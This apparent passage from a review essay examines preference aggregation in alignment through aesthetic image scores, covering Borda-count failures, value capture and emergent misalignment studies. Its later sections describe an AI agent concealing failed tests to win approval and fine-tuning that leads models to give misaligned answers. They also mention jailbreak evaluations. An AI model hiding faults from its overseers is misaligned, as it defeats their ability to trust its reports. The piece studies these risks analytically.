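The ranking also depends on which other pictures are in the dataset. Suppose the developer adds picture C, which everybody likes less than B. The 60% rank the pictures A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A still wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C, an average of 70%, so the model now scores B highest. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, and A would still beat either of the others in a direct vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of voting methods in machine learning,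 describes this as a known failure of the Borda count. It also notes that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a generator can produce endless new outputs and changes as the votes come in.

Voters can gain by lying under this rule. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely said they preferred C to B, A would win again. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but a campaign group voting on a chatbot's political answers might.

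Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the harm. A company trains a chatbot to advise American students on applying to college, and most of its customers come from well-off families. These customers prefer answers about topics other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

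The Borda count ranks options by average value when people's disagreements are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. A score can therefore work well when all the pictures divide people to a similar degree, and is most likely to go wrong when some divide people much more than others.

Mistakes in people's choices can help the learned model, because people make fewer of them when their preferences are strong. Suppose each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, and someone with a preference of 1 unit chooses correctly 73% of the time. In the two-picture example, A then wins only 45% of comparisons, and the learned model correctly favours B. With half as much noise, A wins 53%, and the learned model wrongly favours A again.

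In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average value this can lose in the worst case. Suppose people choose correctly 99.3% of the time between the best and worst possible options, and each person votes once. Under their formula, no training method can guarantee more than about 40% of the average value that full knowledge of people's preferences would allow. RLHF's guarantee is weaker. If training must also keep the model close to its original version, RLHF's loss can grow exponentially as people's choices become more reliable, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no limit. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, looks for a mixture of outputs that no other permitted mixture beats in direct comparisons, and it comes close to the best possible guarantee. Real populations may be much easier to satisfy than these worst cases.

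### What the remedies cost

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy gives each option a spread of possible scores. They tested it on raters' comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labeling which was which. In one version, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on both halves, compared with 89% and 77% when it was trained on each half alone, so the method detected that some information was missing.

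They then used it against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. With an ordinary score trained on both halves, the harmful answer ranked higher 25.1% of the time. Ranking answers by the low end of the spread cut this to 13.4% in the better version, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This is a good trade for a chatbot, which should usually avoid an answer that some raters consider dangerous. In art, the same rule would reject any picture that a small minority strongly disliked, so it would favour inoffensive ones.

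A spread can show that people disagree, but it can't reliably show how much each side cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by their average value from comparisons alone. Developers could ask for ratings instead, because ordinary regression on ratings estimates the average. But people use rating scales differently, and those who give extreme ratings would have more influence, whether or not they feel more strongly.

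Fitting a separate score to each group requires knowing who cast each vote, so developers must keep more personal data. Gölz and colleagues point out that unlabelled voters who give only one comparison each can't be sorted into groups. Assigning someone to the wrong group also makes predictions worse, as it did in the study of retouched portraits.

Personal models avoid averaging across people, but they need many judgements from each person. They also don't help when people must share one result. If a railway station has room for only one picture, somebody still has to decide whether 60 people's mild preference for one picture outweighs 40 people's strong preference for another.

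### Whether to match present taste

All these remedies try to measure preferences better. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, asks whether AI should match those preferences completely. She argues that the alignment problem includes aesthetic value, because the stated aim is to align AI with human values and people value art and beauty too. Discussions of alignment usually concern moral values such as human life and wellbeing.

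She thinks AI could easily fail to share our aesthetic values. Some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the reverse. In an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, she imagines a system that sees people enjoying landscapes with trees, concludes that they like green, and gives them lots of green. A system might also have a different threshold for boredom than people have and keep producing nearly identical paintings.

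Yet Helliwell doesn't want full alignment either. If AI gave people exactly what they think they want, she argues, they would miss out on work like van Gogh's, which many people once thought was bad. She compares this to a sycophantic chatbot. Her conclusion supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's "moderate" view, that AI should align with some human values but not all. She still wants alignment when aesthetic choices have ethical consequences, and she doesn't claim that bad art is as serious as a threat to human life.

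A defender of full alignment can reply that people also value being surprised, so a system aligned with everything they value would sometimes show them something strange. Someone who asks for a picture of a harbour may love an image she would never have thought to describe, and the crowds who now admire van Gogh do so by their own values. On this view, Helliwell's objection applies only to alignment with a narrow target, such as what people choose at a glance today.

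Some of the best examples of valuable misalignment support this reply. Helliwell argues that the extra fingers and misplaced features in AI images have a non-human weirdness that people find interesting. Vlaad (2026) describes artists who write prompts to exploit a generator's biases, which gives their work an aesthetic feature she calls misalignment. These pictures break with conventional taste, but a broad enough target would include them because somebody values them.

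The reply is less convincing for values that don't exist yet. If people come to care about some quality only after living with works that have it, even a complete survey of their present values would miss it. Helliwell says she can't describe such values because she can't yet conceive of them. A defender could add "whatever people will later value" to the target, but a developer can't train on that today. People can also value surprise without knowing which surprises are good, and most work that contemporaries reject stays rejected.

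So Helliwell is right about any target developers can now measure, though her argument doesn't show that people want AI to depart from their values as a whole. Developers could apply her argument by having a generator include a few unusual pictures among the safe ones. People's later endorsements would be a better target than their clicks, though even endorsements couldn't show whether people had discovered something good or just changed their taste.

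### When people adopt the score

A score and people's values can also come to agree because the values change. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes how someone with rich or still-developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and the number comes to dominate her reasoning. In one of his examples, a couple wouldn't go to the opera on holiday because it didn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. Another example, from research on American law schools, is that applicants used to visit schools and think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, but once a magazine began publishing rankings, most aimed for the highest-ranked school they could get into.

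An illustrator could fall into this if her software displayed an aesthetic score. She might still say that she wants her pictures to move people, but pick whichever draft scores higher. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because the illustrator keeps the value in name but applies it by following the score.

Ordinary tests would not detect the problem, because if enough people began to judge pictures by the score, their judgements would agree with it more closely and its measured accuracy would rise. *The message hidden within the pattern* applies Nguyen's idea to AI more broadly and warns of a "reverse alignment problem", in which people simplify their values until machines can satisfy them.

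There is no direct evidence yet that aesthetic scores have this effect on the public, who rarely see them. Developers do see them and may be more at risk. Warnings may not protect them, judging by Nguyen's example of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. Most readers ignored the report, and governments became intensely concerned with their rank. Nguyen does not object to a proxy that people regularly check against their richer values and are willing to drop.

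Influence on someone's taste can also be welcome. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, a chapter on aesthetic alignment, compares prompting a generator to commissioning a house. The client rarely starts with a clear idea of what she wants, and the architect's suggestions help to form it. Professionals often use a prompt to describe a picture they already have in mind, while casual users tend to give a few words and leave the rest to the system. Users who start with a vague idea can work out what they want over several rounds of prompting.

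If that happens, the user started without a finished preference for the generator to match, and its suggestions helped form the one she ended up with. This need not be value capture, which Nguyen defines as taking over an outside standard unchanged. A user who tries several drafts, rejects most and adapts the rest is still working out her own taste. She needs varied drafts to do this, so a generator that always returns the same polished style gives her less to work with.

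### Standards in place of preferences

Julia Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that much alignment work assumes preferences are concrete expressions of values, so a system that matches people's preferences also matches their values. Value capture and half-formed wishes are both reasons to doubt this. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that AI systems should instead meet normative standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

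For an image generator, the role might be that of a good illustrator, who follows the brief even if she dislikes it and offers alternatives when it is vague. But that standard doesn't determine which of two faithful pictures of a harbour is better. A good illustrator also needs taste, so developers might still need a preference model for that part of the job.

The negotiation could also reintroduce the problem of aggregation, because people will disagree about the standards and need a way to settle their disagreements. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a question of governance for a similar reason. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

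### How far taste resembles ethics

Taste is a useful analogy for ethics because neither has an agreed set of correct answers to check a model against. People also disagree about who counts as an expert in either field. A model could predict every rater's moral verdicts and still be wrong about what is right, just as Hume thought a majority could be wrong about a poem.

People can accept private differences in taste much more easily than differences in ethics. If two users like different pictures of a harbour, an image generator can give each the one she likes. But a chatbot can't settle whether a user may cheat his customers by adopting his ethics, because the customers would be harmed. Personal models are therefore a much weaker remedy for disagreement in ethics than in art. They suit matters such as tone and level of detail, which mostly affect the person asking.

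Later events can also correct many judgements outside art. A rater may prefer a confident medical answer to a hesitant one, but the outcomes of patients who follow it are evidence of which was better. Software that looked fine to a reviewer may crash. Chatbot developers ignore this evidence if they train only on immediate approval. For a picture, the closest equivalent is a later judgement, which may show only that taste has changed. Ethics falls in between, since events can show that a policy made people poorer but not whether it was fair.

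Another difference is that a system may have reasons to deceive its judges. A viewer comparing two pictures can see everything she is judging, but someone approving an AI agent's work on a large software project may see little more than the agent's own report. If hiding a failed test is easier than fixing the fault and wins as much approval, training on approval can reward hiding it. An image generator can exploit a purple sheen without knowing anything about the people who voted, whereas a capable agent could work out what its judges will check and conceal the rest. Even if an image score held up under heavy optimisation, that would be weak evidence that approval is a safe training signal for such an agent.

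Helliwell also says in the interview that people who dislike what a current generator makes can switch it off, whereas the fear about superintelligent AI is that they would lose that option. Her case for tolerating some misalignment is strongest where people can switch the system off.

### Unpopular taste and misaligned answers

Taste and ethics may be less separate inside a language model than these differences suggest. Researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they call *emergent misalignment*. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) tested whether training a model on unpopular aesthetic preferences could do the same.

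He had noticed that models with emergent misalignment tended to like unpopular art, music and atmospheres. He selected some of these preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 generate more. In each training example, a user asks an open question about aesthetics and the model states an unpopular preference. Nothing in the examples is harmful. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the questions from the original research 15.9% of the time on average.

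As a control, Woodruff trained the model on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly. This produced notably fewer misaligned answers, although the research note gives the control rates only in charts. He also made four datasets of longer answers, varying whether the preference was popular and how strongly it was expressed. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when they were stated mildly and explained at length. He found similar results with a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

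The controls make it unlikely that simply expressing opinions caused the effect, but they don't show that unpopularity alone did. Woodruff started from preferences that misaligned models had already expressed, and these may be more closely linked to misalignment than most unpopular tastes. A random set of unpopular tastes might have less effect. He also checked how unpopular his chosen preferences were by asking language models, not people.

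One reader of the note asked whether the model had learned to say evil things or just unpopular ones, which could be tested with views that are popular but harmful, or unpopular but ethical. Another reported that training a model to give crude, scatological answers also caused misalignment, so the effect may not be specific to aesthetics.

A likely explanation is that the model treats taste as a clue to what kind of character it is playing. Qureshi's interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes how Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a person's favourite soup and composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found emergent misalignment under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.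 *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests that bad behaviour spreads because, although models can learn narrow bad behaviour, becoming bad in general is a more stable and efficient solution. Good behaviour may spread too. In preliminary results from *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, training on well-aligned answers about bioethics also improved answers about environmental policy.

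None of this suggests that people with unusual taste have worse morals, or that a model which only scores paintings learns any morals. Woodruff's models stated the preferences as their own. A useful follow-up would be to train a model to describe the same tastes as someone else's, or to give them when a user asks for an unpopular opinion. If the misalignment disappeared, a chatbot could probably learn about a user's odd taste without adopting a hostile character. Until someone runs that test, developers who fine-tune a chatbot on one person's unusual preferences should also check its answers to questions unrelated to taste.
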